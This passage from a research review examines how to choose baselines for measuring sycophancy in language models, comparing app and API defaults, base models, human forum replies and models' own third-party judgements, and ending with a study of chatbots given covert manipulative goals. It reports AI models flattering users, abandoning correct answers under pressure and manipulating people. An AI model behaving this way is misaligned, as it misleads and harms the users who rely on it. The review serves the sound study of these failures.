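| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% → 89% | 39% → 61% | 63% → 59% | 11% → 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% → 93% | 33% → 64% | 45% → 60% | 22% → 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 96% → 96% | 75% → 92% | 63% → 93% | 20% → 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89% → 90% | 40% → 46% | 62% → 63% | 82% → 43% |

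The apps were usually more sycophantic than the API, but the largest difference was in the opposite direction. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 82% of conflicts through the API and in only 43% through the app. Suppose a new instruction brought the rate to 60%. The instruction would appear to reduce moral sycophancy by 22 points compared with the API default, but to increase it by 17 points compared with the app.

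The exact percentages in the first three columns may be inaccurate because GPT-4o judged the replies. When two people checked 100 replies, they agreed with each other 74–83% of the time, depending on the measure, but with GPT-4o only 59–70% of the time. GPT-4o found that 53% of the replies accepted the writer's framing, while the two people found 31% and 36%. If GPT-4o overcounts equally in both settings, much of the error cancels when one subtracts the API figure from the app figure, but it might overcount more for one style than the other. The moral sycophancy results avoid this problem because they depend only on the models' verdicts. Those results differ between API and app for all four models.

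Random variation does not explain the main pattern. Klem and Peters repeated the comparison for three of the models with the API's temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, and all 12 conclusions about statistical significance stayed the same. But individual replies did vary. On the three measures that GPT-4o judged, the app's three replies to a prompt received the same score only 76% of the time. A default is therefore better understood as a range of likely replies than as a single text, and a researcher who saves one reply may have an unusual one.

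The direction of the difference also depends on the model and the kind of sycophancy. Klem and Peters describe an earlier study in which Kirgis and colleagues held 20-turn conversations with OpenAI models and rated the intensity of overt praise and sycophancy. GPT-4o averaged 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 scored almost the same in both. So researchers cannot estimate what the public sees by adding a fixed correction to API results. Yet 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy in language models relied primarily on APIs, according to a review that Klem and Peters cite.

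### Hidden instructions, personal histories and new versions

The apps may differ from the APIs because companies add a system prompt, a set of instructions that users usually do not see. Apps can also have extra safety filters, send different questions to different models, or use memories of earlier conversations. Klem and Peters could not tell which of these caused the differences. An assistant that a researcher calls uninstructed may therefore be following the company's instructions about warmth.

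Klem and Peters started a new conversation for every prompt, which prevented earlier exchanges from affecting the replies. But a regular user's assistant may draw on months of conversations and on preferences the user has set. The user has then partly shaped the default style they receive, and a new account can't reproduce it. Researchers could ask participants to use their own accounts, but each participant would then have a different baseline.

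Defaults can also change during a study. Klem and Peters collected the open-ended replies by May 4, 2026. On May 5, before they had collected the moral verdicts, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's default model. They sensibly kept the model constant by having their software select GPT-5.3 explicitly, so their moral sycophancy figure for ChatGPT describes a model that users by then had to select, not the default. A study that ran through the last week of April 2025 would have had a worse problem, since it could have spanned both the flattering GPT-4o update and its withdrawal under the same product name.

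Two of the arguments for the default thus support different defaults. The API is cheaper to use and easier to control, but many people never encounter its default. They encounter the app's instead, but researchers cannot see all of the app's instructions or stop it from changing. For a decision about a consumer product, the app is still the better reference. For measuring the effect of an added instruction on a model, the API is usually better, as long as nobody assumes the effect will be the same size in the app.

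In either case, other researchers can reproduce the baseline only if the study records:

- the exact model identifier, the dates of collection, and whether the researchers selected the model or accepted the one on offer;
- whether they used the API or an app, and which one;
- the full text of any system prompt, or the fact that the company did not disclose it;
- the temperature, reasoning effort and length limit, including any that they left at the provider's setting or could not control;
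- the state of the account, including its memory, custom instructions and access to tools such as web search;
- the number of replies to each prompt, and how they handled failed ones.

Researchers should also publish the replies, as Klem and Peters did with all 57,000 of theirs. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody can generate new replies in its default style, but others can still measure the saved ones or show them to new readers. Saved replies are less useful for experiments in which participants converse with the assistant. Later replies depend on what the participant has already written, so a transcript from one participant cannot serve as the baseline for another.

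## Does a base model make a better baseline?

If supervised fine-tuning and preference training slant an assistant's default style, one remedy is to use the base model as the baseline, since its style should not have that slant. The base model also knows roughly what the finished assistant knows.

There is good evidence that a base model makes a better baseline for confidence. Nakkiran et al. and Sanz-Guerrero et al. both found that a base model's confidence tends to match its accuracy better than a tuned model's does. The evidence is different for flattery and agreement, which three studies from October and November 2026 tracked through training.

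### Agreement and validation, stage by stage

Most developers publish only the finished model. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three open families whose developers also release the versions in between: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. They ran three tests on the version from each stage:

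- **Opinions.** A user describes their background and views, then asks which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language research the model supports. Siding with the user half the time is neutral.
- **Pressure on facts.** The model answers 500 mathematical and 500 medical questions. When it is right, a user insists on a wrong answer, sometimes claiming expertise or citing an invented paper. The score is the share of these challenges that turn a right answer into a wrong one.
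- **Social sycophancy.** The model responds to requests for advice, to accounts of personal conflicts from Reddit, and to statements with built-in assumptions. GPT-4o judges whether each reply validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's framing.

The table gives the range across the three families. The rows on validation, guidance and framing cover only requests for advice, and the base models' social scores leave out incoherent replies.

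| Measure | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social sycophancy, combined score | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–87% |
| Validates the user | 37–47% | 65–84% | 61–89% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 37–59% | 87–90% | 87–94% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 91–94% | 90–96% | 82–96% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 92–94% |
| Gives up a right answer | 59–78% | 51–61% | 43–68% |

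The base model looks like a less slanted reference for validation and directness, but not for opinions, because it already sides with the user about 72% of the time. If a final model agrees 93% of the time, a researcher using the base model as the baseline would measure 21 points of sycophancy, even though the final model is 43 points above the neutral rate of 50%.

Base models do even worse on framing, accepting the user's premise in over 90% of their replies to requests for advice. GPT-4o, which scored the replies, may have overestimated that figure, as it probably did for Klem and Peters. But it scored every training stage, and its scores showed no general rise after the base model.

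Preference training added little in these families. It raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose most in its last training stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which added 11.7 points. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* had found that preference training had a much larger effect on the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, more than doubling the influence of a user's stance. That model is bigger and the test was different, so the results need not conflict.

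Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the habit in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates answers agreeing with the user from answers that disagree, and measured how strongly samples of the data activated it. Fine-tuning examples activated it about as strongly as preference examples in SmolLM3 and somewhat less strongly in OLMo 3, but each model was trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples.

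This evidence is weaker than the test scores. Tülu 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of maths problems, including one about a Mr Johnson taking his children to the pool. The direction probably responds to cheerful wording or named characters as well as to sycophancy.

The results also don't rule out preference training as a cause. Frontier models that had been through preference training wrote a sizeable portion of the fine-tuning examples, so raters' taste for agreement could have reached SmolLM3 and the others through those examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this influence, and that three families of small models may not represent larger models.

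### How solid the base models' scores are

Base models often answered the social questions with repetition or with turns of an imaginary conversation. GPT-4o-mini, used as a grader, rated only 15% to 48% of their replies both coherent and relevant, depending on the model family and the question set. For most of the tuned versions, the figure was over 90%.

Excluding incoherent replies changes the result considerably. OLMo 3's base model validated the user in 26% of all its replies to requests for advice, but in 47% of the coherent ones. Incoherent replies don't validate the user, so counting them makes a base model look more restrained than it is. But excluding them may also skew the result, because the remaining replies may come from easier questions, on which the model would behave differently anyway.

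Base models were not a usable baseline for moral sycophancy, measured as how often a model clears both sides of a Reddit conflict. In Yang and colleagues' results, SmolLM3's base model did so in 0.1% of conflicts and its final model in 60.5%, while OLMo 3 went from 98.6% to 87.5%. Each base model gave nearly the same verdict whatever the post contained, and the two happened to give opposite verdicts. The changes therefore don't show that training made SmolLM3 far more sycophantic and OLMo 3 somewhat less.

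### Giving up a right answer

In the last row of the table, all three final models gave up right answers under pressure less often than their base models did, but nearly all of the improvement was on mathematical questions. On those, the rate fell from 66% to 25% in SmolLM3 and from 55% to 25% in Tülu 3. On medical questions, it rose from 66% to 80% in SmolLM3 and from 61% to 72% in Tülu 3. OLMo 3's rate fell by 16 points on mathematical questions and hardly changed on medical ones.

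The prompts may also have made the base models look weaker. Tuned models were given an ordinary conversation, while base models were given a transcript in which "Revised Answer:" came straight after the user's objection, which strongly implies that the answer should change. In half of the challenges, for both base and tuned models, the user's claim came before the question, so the prompt contained no earlier answer for the model to keep.

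Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested one of the same base models, Llama 3.1, and got very different results. They used multiple-choice questions and measured the probability the model gave each option. When the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base model abandoned at most about 20% of its right answers, regardless of its initial confidence. When the user proposed a particular wrong answer, it switched about half the time. In Yang and colleagues' test, where the user always names a wrong answer, it gave way 59% of the time.

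Base models tend to repeat an answer someone has suggested, but a bare objection contains no answer to repeat. Tuned models abandon their answers even after a bare objection. At equal certainty, every tuned version that Yao and colleagues could compare with its base abandoned more answers than the base did. This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

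Yao and colleagues also explain why a count of changed answers can mislead. Call a model's *lead* the log-odds by which it favours its own answer over the one the user suggests, and the *push* the amount by which the suggestion shrinks that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if

push ≥ lead

Suppose a base model assigns the right answer 3 times the probability of a wrong one. If a user's claim then makes the wrong answer 5 times likelier relative to the right one, the model switches to the wrong answer. Now suppose a tuned model assigns the right answer 100 times the probability of the wrong one, and the same claim makes the wrong answer 20 times likelier relative to the right one. The tuned model keeps its answer, even though the claim shifted the odds by a much larger factor.

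Post-training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, while accuracy mostly changed by a few points. With the base model as the baseline, a tuned model can therefore look less suggestible just because it is more confident, which also makes its wrong answers harder to correct.

Even the tendency to credit some sources more than others begins in pretraining. Yao and colleagues put claims before the question and attributed them to various speakers. Base models shifted their answers more for a professor than for a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". They also shifted their answers after a sentence that endorsed nothing, such as "One of the listed options is B", and in most base models a professor's claim had only a slightly larger effect. Post-training widened these differences in three of the model families but almost never reversed the large ones.

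### Differences between base models

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether base models are sycophantic. As Yao and colleagues recount, Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that training on human feedback neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist reran part of the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

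In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues used the same questions on Google's PaLM models and found that both size and instruction tuning increased agreement with the user. Agreement rose by 19.8% between the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions and by a further 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning made the smallest model repeat the user's opinion 26.0% more often. Wei and colleagues had no firm explanation for the effect of size, but suggested that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's view.

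Size cannot be the whole explanation, because SmolLM3's base model has only 3 billion parameters and agrees 71% of the time on questions from the same sets. The laboratories trained their base models on different text, and their findings may all be correct for the models they tested.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, give the widest view of this variety, with 741 saved versions from 30 lines of open models. Their test uses short moral accounts, one of them by somebody who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another, so every model starts from the same position. The user then states the opposite opinion, and the model gives a second verdict. Because models sometimes change a planted verdict for no reason at all, Huang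 and Cai subtract the rate at which they do so after a neutral remark:

yielding = (chance of a changed verdict after the user disagrees) − (chance of a changed verdict after a neutral remark)

OLMo 3's base model scored 0.54, meaning that disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict by 54 percentage points. In most of the model lines, the model already yielded to disagreement before post-training. The score typically changed by 0.11 between the base and final models, rising in some lines and falling in others. It moved in opposite directions for two assistants built from the same OLMo 3 base.

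Huang and Cai found that bare challenges also usually worked before post-training, which conflicts with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models were steady. The results may differ because Yao and colleagues challenged right answers that the model had reached itself, while a planted verdict may be one the model would never have given.

The average also obscures a problem with comparing replies question by question. Huang and Cai tested how well earlier versions of a model predict which accounts the released model yields on most, beyond what its answers without pressure already predict. For six released models, the base model reduced the remaining prediction error by at most 15%, while the version saved after preference training reduced it by 85% to 98%. Models that skipped supervised fine-tuning stayed much closer to their base. But for an ordinary assistant, subtracting the base model's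 reaction to each question mostly subtracts a pattern unrelated to the assistant's own.

### Getting a comparable text

A base model has no single style to use as a baseline, because it continues in the style of its prompt. After "Question: Does Lunarel help with sleep? Answer:" it might write like a health website. After "Sarah, who swears by Lunarel, replied:" it would probably write like a satisfied customer. The researcher has to choose a prompt, and that choice sets the style even if the prompt contains no instructions.

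The best evidence that base models write like people depends on such a choice. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* gave each model the first 500 words of English texts of many kinds and compared its continuations with what the human authors wrote next. It measured six dimensions of style, such as how narrative or abstract a text is, based on 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 differed from the human continuations about as much as the two halves of the human texts differed from each other. Given the opening of a memoir about hope, it continued in plain prose, while GPT-4.5 used many descriptive adjectives.

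This shows that a base model can keep to a human style when it has 500 words of it to follow, but with a question about a supplement it has only a dozen words. The researchers could put several sample answers before the question, but then they would be setting the baseline's style themselves. Sample answers can also teach the model to agree with the user. For part of their analysis, Yang and colleagues showed base models five worked examples before each question, alternating between answers that agreed and disagreed with the user so that the examples would demonstrate only the format.

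The content is just as hard to control. A baseline for the Lunarel reply has to make the same three claims and no others, but *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* set no such condition. It told the tuned models that their continuations did not need to be factually correct. Llama's continuation of the memoir introduced a doctor who was not in the original.

A researcher could generate hundreds of answers and keep the few with the right claims, but selection can also change the style. The coherence filter nearly doubled the rate of validation in OLMo 3's base model, and a content filter might have a similar effect. In languages other than English, the difficulty may arise before any filtering, since the benchmark's researchers found no base model that truly worked in Czech.

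### AI text in the pretraining data

The case for base models assumes that assistant training has not influenced them. This was largely true when people wrote nearly all the text available for pretraining. A recent base model's training data may include a great many chatbot replies, and the model can learn an assistant's style by predicting them.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compares davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic tests contaminated the air. The researchers could not rule out that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral had been trained on other language models' output. Davinci-002 did especially well on a dimension on which most other models did poorly, which measures how much a text relies on its situation, with words like "here" and "later", rather than spelling out its references. The researchers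 suggest that its cleaner training may be the reason.

However, they did not measure how much AI text any model had been trained on, and Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall despite the possible contamination. Their test may have hidden the effect of contamination. A model continuing 500 words of a human memoir is unlikely to write like a chatbot, but it could do so if the prompt were a question to an assistant.

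Developers also add such material on purpose. Late in pretraining, many run a stage called mid-training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. For OLMo 3, this set included instructions with answers. Huang and Cai found that yielding jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of that stage, so the model released as "base" already had the increase. Huang and Cai did not isolate the instruction data as the cause, and such data does not always have this effect. The pretraining mix of Apertus, a Swiss model, also contained instruction-style text, but its yielding stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27.

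Using an earlier version of OLMo 3 would avoid the jump, but at the end of its first pretraining stage, the model barely had stable verdicts for a user to influence. It changed 46% of the planted verdicts after a neutral remark.

### A ceiling at the base model's level

A base model is the right reference for one purpose, measuring what later training changed. It doesn't have to be neutral for this, just as a patient's weight before a diet doesn't have to be healthy for a doctor to record the change. Shapira and colleagues propose a safeguard based on this kind of comparison, in which preference training should never make a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief than it was at the start.

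Many trained models would satisfy that rule, including one that had learned nothing. They therefore choose the model that stays closest to the result of ordinary preference training, with closeness measured by KL divergence. Their Theorem 6 proves that there is exactly one such model, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every reply that agrees with the false belief:

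λ = max{0, (1/β) × log(*m*₁ / *m*₀)}

Here β is the strength of optimisation, *m*₁ is the average of the reward weight e^(β*r*) over the starting model's agreeing replies, and *m*₀ is its average over the replies that correct the user. If correcting replies have the higher average weight, the penalty is zero and training is unchanged. Otherwise the penalty is just large enough to return the rate of agreement to the starting model's level. It subtracts the same amount from the reward of every agreeing reply, so it does not affect how training ranks those replies against each other for clarity or organisation.

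In the earlier example, one extra unit of reward raised the share of flattering replies from 20% to about 40% at β = 1. If the extra unit is for agreement with a false belief instead, the formula gives λ = 1, which cancels the extra reward and keeps the share at 20%.

The penalty also covers cases that average rewards would miss. If agreeing replies score like the flattering ones in the earlier example (mostly −1 but occasionally 3), λ is 0 at β = 0.1 but 0.85 at β = 1.

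The rule treats whatever level of agreement the starting model has as acceptable, so the result depends on which model that is. It is usually a fine-tuned assistant, not the raw base model.

Yang and colleagues found that when a user insisted on a wrong answer, OLMo 3 gave way 78% of the time as a base model, 61% after supervised fine-tuning and 68% in its final form. If the maximum allowed rate were the fine-tuned model's, the final model would have to improve by 7 points. The final model would already meet a maximum set at the base model's rate, even though it abandons two thirds of its right answers when a user insists on a wrong one.

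If a developer extended the rule to social sycophancy, the base model would be the stricter baseline. OLMo 3 scored 53% for social sycophancy as a base model, 84% after fine-tuning and 87% at the end of training. Capping the final model at the fine-tuned model's score would remove 3 points of sycophancy and leave the 31 added by fine-tuning.

The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because users often imply their beliefs and a reply can endorse one through selective emphasis. During training, a model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues have not yet trained a model with their correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several replies.

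A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper also offers a version with a single penalty that holds down average agreement. That version would let a model agree more with some false beliefs as long as it agreed less with others. A base model and the assistant built from it show little similarity in when they yield, so a developer would have to check individual questions to notice the increases.

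## Does human writing make a better baseline?

Human writers have never been through preference training, so their text is the next candidate for a baseline. Much of the evidence on sycophancy relies on comparing models with people. Klem and Peters tested apps and APIs, and Yang and colleagues tested base models, using measures from ELEPHANT, a benchmark that scores an assistant by how much more it flatters than people do.

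### How ELEPHANT scores an assistant

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A reply can protect face by affirming the person or avoiding anything that would challenge them. The benchmark's four measures, already described, are validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing, and moral sycophancy.

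For the first three, GPT-4o reads each reply and answers yes or no. The model's score on a set of prompts is then

score = average of (*s*_model − *s*_human)

where *s* is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A score of zero means that the model does it as often as people do.

The human replies come from two datasets. The first contains 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, taken from earlier studies that compared human and AI advisers. The second contains the 2,000 Reddit posts from which Klem and Peters drew theirs. The forum's readers had blamed the writer of every post in this set, and the human reply to each post is the comment with the most votes.

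Across 11 models, the assistants protected the user's face about 45 percentage points more often than people did. Cheng, Yu and colleagues give the human rates for the general requests. For the Reddit posts, the human rate can be narrowed to a range using the models' scores. No model can accept the user's framing more than 100% of the time, so if one model scores 50 points above people, people accept it at most about 50% of the time. Another model scores 21 points below people, and its rate can't be below zero, so people accept the framing at least 21% of the time.

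| Behaviour | People, general advice | Models' average gap | People, writer at fault | Models' average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates | 22% | +50 | at most 24% | +50 |
| Is indirect | 21% | +63 | at most 13% | +57 |
| Accepts framing | 60% | +28 | 21–50% | +34 |

The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the four newer assistants that Klem and Peters tested all still validated the writer at least three times as often as people do. One of the four is Gemini 3 Flash, a successor to Gemini 1.5 Flash, the only older model that had matched people on this measure.

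### People accept the framing too

In ELEPHANT, even people accept the framing of general requests in 60% of their replies. In one example, someone who has had a few bad falls on a longboard, and was nearly hit by a car, asks how to become more fearless. An assistant offers strategies for rebuilding confidence, which ELEPHANT counts as accepting the framing. A human adviser replies that fear is a valuable friend, which counts as challenging it.

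The choice of baseline changes which problem looks most urgent. Framing is the assistants' most common fault, appearing in 88% of replies, ahead of indirectness at 84% and validation at 72%, but it is also the fault on which they differ least from people, with a gap of 28 points. Cheng, Yu and colleagues leave that choice to the reader and also report scores against a baseline of zero, which assumes that the ideal assistant would never do any of these things.

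Neither baseline is clearly right. Many questions have sound premises, so an adviser who accepted none would be tiresome and often mistaken, but nobody has established that 60% is the right share to accept. The researchers had no human replies for a set of 3,777 statements with questionable assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", and used 50% as the reference. The models accepted 86% of those statements.

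The 60% may also be too high. The researchers told GPT-4o that advice seldom challenges a premise and that it should judge conservatively, which pushes doubtful cases towards "accepts". In their check of 150 replies, GPT-4o's labels matched the majority of three human judges 85% of the time, but Klem and Peters found much lower agreement on this measure. If GPT-4o overcounts equally for people and assistants, the gap between them is more reliable than either rate.

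Training a model towards a human baseline also teaches it human habits. Cheng, Yu and colleagues trained a small Llama model on pairs of replies in which the better one matched what the human adviser had done. On general requests, training on validation took the model from 59 points above people to 12 points below. Training on framing changed little, taking it from 30 points above people to 32. If that training had worked perfectly, the model would still have accepted the user's framing in 60% of its replies, because that was the target.

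### The 49% figure

The best-known comparison with people appeared in *Science* in 2026. In its preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 assistants explicitly endorsed what a user had done. The published version, as Tappin quotes it, reports that the assistants "affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans on average".

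The 49% is a gap in percentage points. People endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the assistants did so 38 to 55 points more often, according to a chart reproduced by The Decoder, a technology news site. The average assistant therefore endorsed it about 88% of the time, more than twice the human rate. A relative increase of 49% would put the average at 58%, below the least sycophantic assistant's 77%.

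The figure covers only replies that took a side. The typical model gave 885 such replies to the 3,027 general requests, and the set differed from model to model. An assistant that endorses people openly but turns vague when it disapproves would score higher than one that states both approval and disapproval, even if the two approved of the same actions.

The researchers chose Reddit posts on which readers had already blamed the writer, so the human endorsement rate was 0% by design. The assistants endorsed the writer 51% of the time. The human rate works as a standard of judgement, but it is little evidence of how often people in general excuse each other.

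### What the experiments compared

The article's claim about harm comes from experiments that included no human advisers. The preprint reports two. In the first, 804 people each read about a conflict in which Reddit readers had blamed the narrator. They then read an AI reply that either endorsed the narrator's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit readers, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants in both experiments answered on scales from 1 to 7.

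| | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Reading about a conflict | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Discussing one's own | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The numbers measure the difference between people who used the sycophantic AI and people who used the other one. The effects are large for such brief exposure, and they held whether the AI's writing style was human-like or machine-like.

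However, the other AI in one experiment was instructed, according to Tappin, to respond as someone who considers the user's actions "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it was not neutral. The 1.04-point difference is therefore between people whose AI took their side and people whose AI condemned them. If flattery and condemnation moved people equally far, each would account for about half a point. The experiment cannot show whether they did, because it had no group with a balanced chatbot and no group without a chatbot.

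Condemnation may have been the less accurate response in some conversations. The researchers asked people to recall ambiguous situations so that their opinions could change. In an ambiguous conflict, a chatbot that calls the user's behaviour morally unacceptable is also slanted, but against the user.

The two chatbots also differed in content. The sycophantic one was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's view. This omission, more than the praise, may be why some people thought less about apologising. In the experiments on political attitudes, the choice of facts likewise mattered more than validation.

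### Strangers and friends

Tappin's main objection is that the humans were mostly anonymous people on Reddit, along with some advice columnists. Someone who has quarrelled with a sister is more likely to talk to a spouse or a friend, and Tappin suspects that they are more sycophantic than the condemning chatbot and possibly more so than ordinary assistants.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which people serve as the baseline. If friends endorsed each other's actions 80% of the time (an invented figure), the assistants' lead would shrink from 49 points to 8, even though the assistants would be just as approving as before.

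Cheng, Yu and colleagues give a partial answer, arguing that a friend has reasons for restraint that an assistant lacks, because the friend has to live with the consequences of the advice and may also know the sister. This is plausible, but so is the opposite, since friends also have to live with the consequences of telling each other unwelcome truths. None of these studies measured what friends say.

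A better defence is that strangers are sometimes the right comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues point out that people often seek advice hoping for an outside opinion. A person who posts on a forum where strangers assign blame has asked for one, and an assistant that sides with whoever is using it fails to provide it. It doesn't matter whether the person's friends would have failed in the same way.

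Given this objection, the 49% cannot show that people are worse off for asking an assistant instead of whomever they would have asked, but it can still show that assistants approve of people far more readily than disinterested readers do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues claim only to describe how common the behaviour is, not to define how an assistant should behave, and they note that their human answers probably reflect American norms.

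The top-voted comment is also atypical of what strangers write, since thousands of readers may have chosen it for being sharp or funny. One of ELEPHANT's examples opens with "YTA big time here", where "YTA" is the forum's abbreviation for "you're the asshole". A random comment would probably be milder, and no harder to collect.

### Flattery or a different moral judgement?

Suppose an assistant tells a man that he was right to hide his income from his girlfriend, and most people disagree. The assistant may be flattering him, or it may hold a more lenient view of secrecy and would have said the same about anyone. Comparing its answer with people's answers doesn't show which. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) criticises both ELEPHANT and the *Science* article on these grounds, since models are known to differ from people in their moral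 judgements.

Their alternative compares a model with itself. They gave seven models 200 posts from the same Reddit forum. First they asked each model, in five different wordings, to comment on the narrator's actions as if the narrator were somebody else, and took the majority verdict. Then they sent the same post as an ordinary message from a user. If the model blames the narrator in the first case but not in the second, it has withheld a criticism it was able to make.

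All seven models often withheld their criticisms, at rates from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3. They rarely turned approval into blame, but there were few approvals to change. Claude never did so, but it had cleared the narrator in only 12 cases, or 6% of posts.

The method also works where no human baseline exists. When the researchers added that the user had recently been sad, lonely or in some other emotional state, Gemini 2.5 Flash became 17 to 25 points more sycophantic. A human baseline for this would require new replies from people who knew about the user's mood.

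A model's own opinion is a poor baseline if it is lenient. When judging a third party, Claude blamed the narrator in 94% of posts and Qwen 2.5 in 58%. Qwen therefore had fewer criticisms to withhold, and a model that approved of everyone would get a perfect score. Comparing that model's judgments with human ones would reveal its leniency. The two requests also differ in more than the person addressed, because only the first asks for an evaluation.

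ELEPHANT's test for moral sycophancy separates flattery from moral outlook. Cheng, Yu and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit readers had cleared the writer and the other person was clearly at fault. They had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. A model with an unusual moral outlook should still blame one side, but on average the models tested cleared both narrators in 48% of conflicts.

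This score doesn't include a human comparison. Using it assumes that people would back the same side whichever version they read, but a reader who has heard only the wrongdoer's account might well side with the wrongdoer. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, also found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If the lost detail is the insult that started the quarrel, clearing the second narrator may be correct. Keeping only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial.

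Refusals distort the score in the other direction. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cleared both narrators in only 15% of conflicts, one of the two lowest rates, but it declined to give a verdict in 51%. It cleared both in about 31% of the conflicts it did judge.

In another ELEPHANT test, Cheng, Yu and colleagues rewrote users' posts in the third person, so that the model was no longer talking to the person it was judging. On posts where the writer was at fault, GPT-4o's lead over people fell from 76 points to 32 in validation and from 87 to 43 in indirectness. Its lead in accepting the post's framing rose slightly, from 34 to 41. This suggests that roughly half of GPT-4o's lead in validation and indirectness depended on addressing the user directly. The rest may come from a general habit of writing gently about everybody, which is part of a default style but is not flattery of the user.

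### Length and content

Even if flattery could be measured perfectly, comparing a forum comment with an assistant's reply would not isolate presentation, because the two also differ in length, in the advice they give and in what they leave out.

Length alone could produce much of the gap in validation. ELEPHANT marks each reply as validating or not, so a longer reply has more chances to be marked as validating. Suppose every sentence, whether by a person or an assistant, has a 5% chance of containing a validating phrase. A reply of five sentences would then validate the user 23% of the time and a reply of 25 sentences 72% of the time, almost exactly the rates for people and assistants. The sentence counts are invented, and length is surely not the whole explanation, since many assistants open with validation. But the example shows why researchers should compare replies of similar length or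 count validating phrases per sentence.

This objection doesn't explain the gap in framing. GPT-4o is told to record a challenge if any part of a reply pushes back, so longer replies should challenge users more often. The assistants' replies are longer, but they challenge users less often.

Framing has a different limitation because it is mostly a matter of content. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the ELEPHANT paper, separates measures of how a reply presents things (emotional validation and indirect language) from measures of what it tells the user (accepting their framing and endorsing their behaviour). The overall score of 45 points averages both kinds, so it does not estimate the effect of presentation, and it describes the texts rather than what readers come to believe.

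In principle, researchers can hold the content constant by giving human writers the facts to include. A pharmacist asked about Lunarel might add a warning about alcohol that the assistant never mentioned. If the pharmacist is instead given the three claims and a word limit, and must use every claim and add nothing else, the text will differ from the assistant's mainly in presentation. The advice in ELEPHANT was not collected this way, and much of it could not have been, because advisers disagree about what to tell someone after a quarrel.

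### Information cards in place of a chatbot

Researchers can also replace the chatbot with fixed text. In the Google DeepMind study of manipulation by Akbulut and colleagues, about a third of the 10,101 participants from the United Kingdom, the United States and India turned over six one-sided information cards, while the others talked with Gemini 3 Pro.

The cards were presented as other people's opinions. In the policy experiments they were described as summaries of top search results, in finance as the views of analysts, and in health as reviews from a focus group. None of these analysts or reviewers existed, since the funds and supplements were fictitious. The paper calls the policy arguments "pre-written" but does not say who wrote any of the cards, so it is unclear whether they count as human writing.

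A participant whose cards promoted the fast-acting sleep aid saw three glowing reviews of it and three complaints about the slower one. To show how strongly the cards worked, the table gives the researchers' count of participants who started out neutral or leaning towards the promoted option and moved at least halfway from there to complete certainty.

| | Cards | Chatbot with a covert goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
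|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds that a view was strengthened with the chatbot to the odds with the cards. For the chatbot told to manipulate, the ratio was 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health, and they conclude that AI manipulation was most effective in finance and least effective in health. But this chatbot strengthened views more often in health (59% of cases) than in finance (49%). The ratio was higher in finance because the finance cards strengthened hardly anyone's view, while the health cards strengthened most people's.

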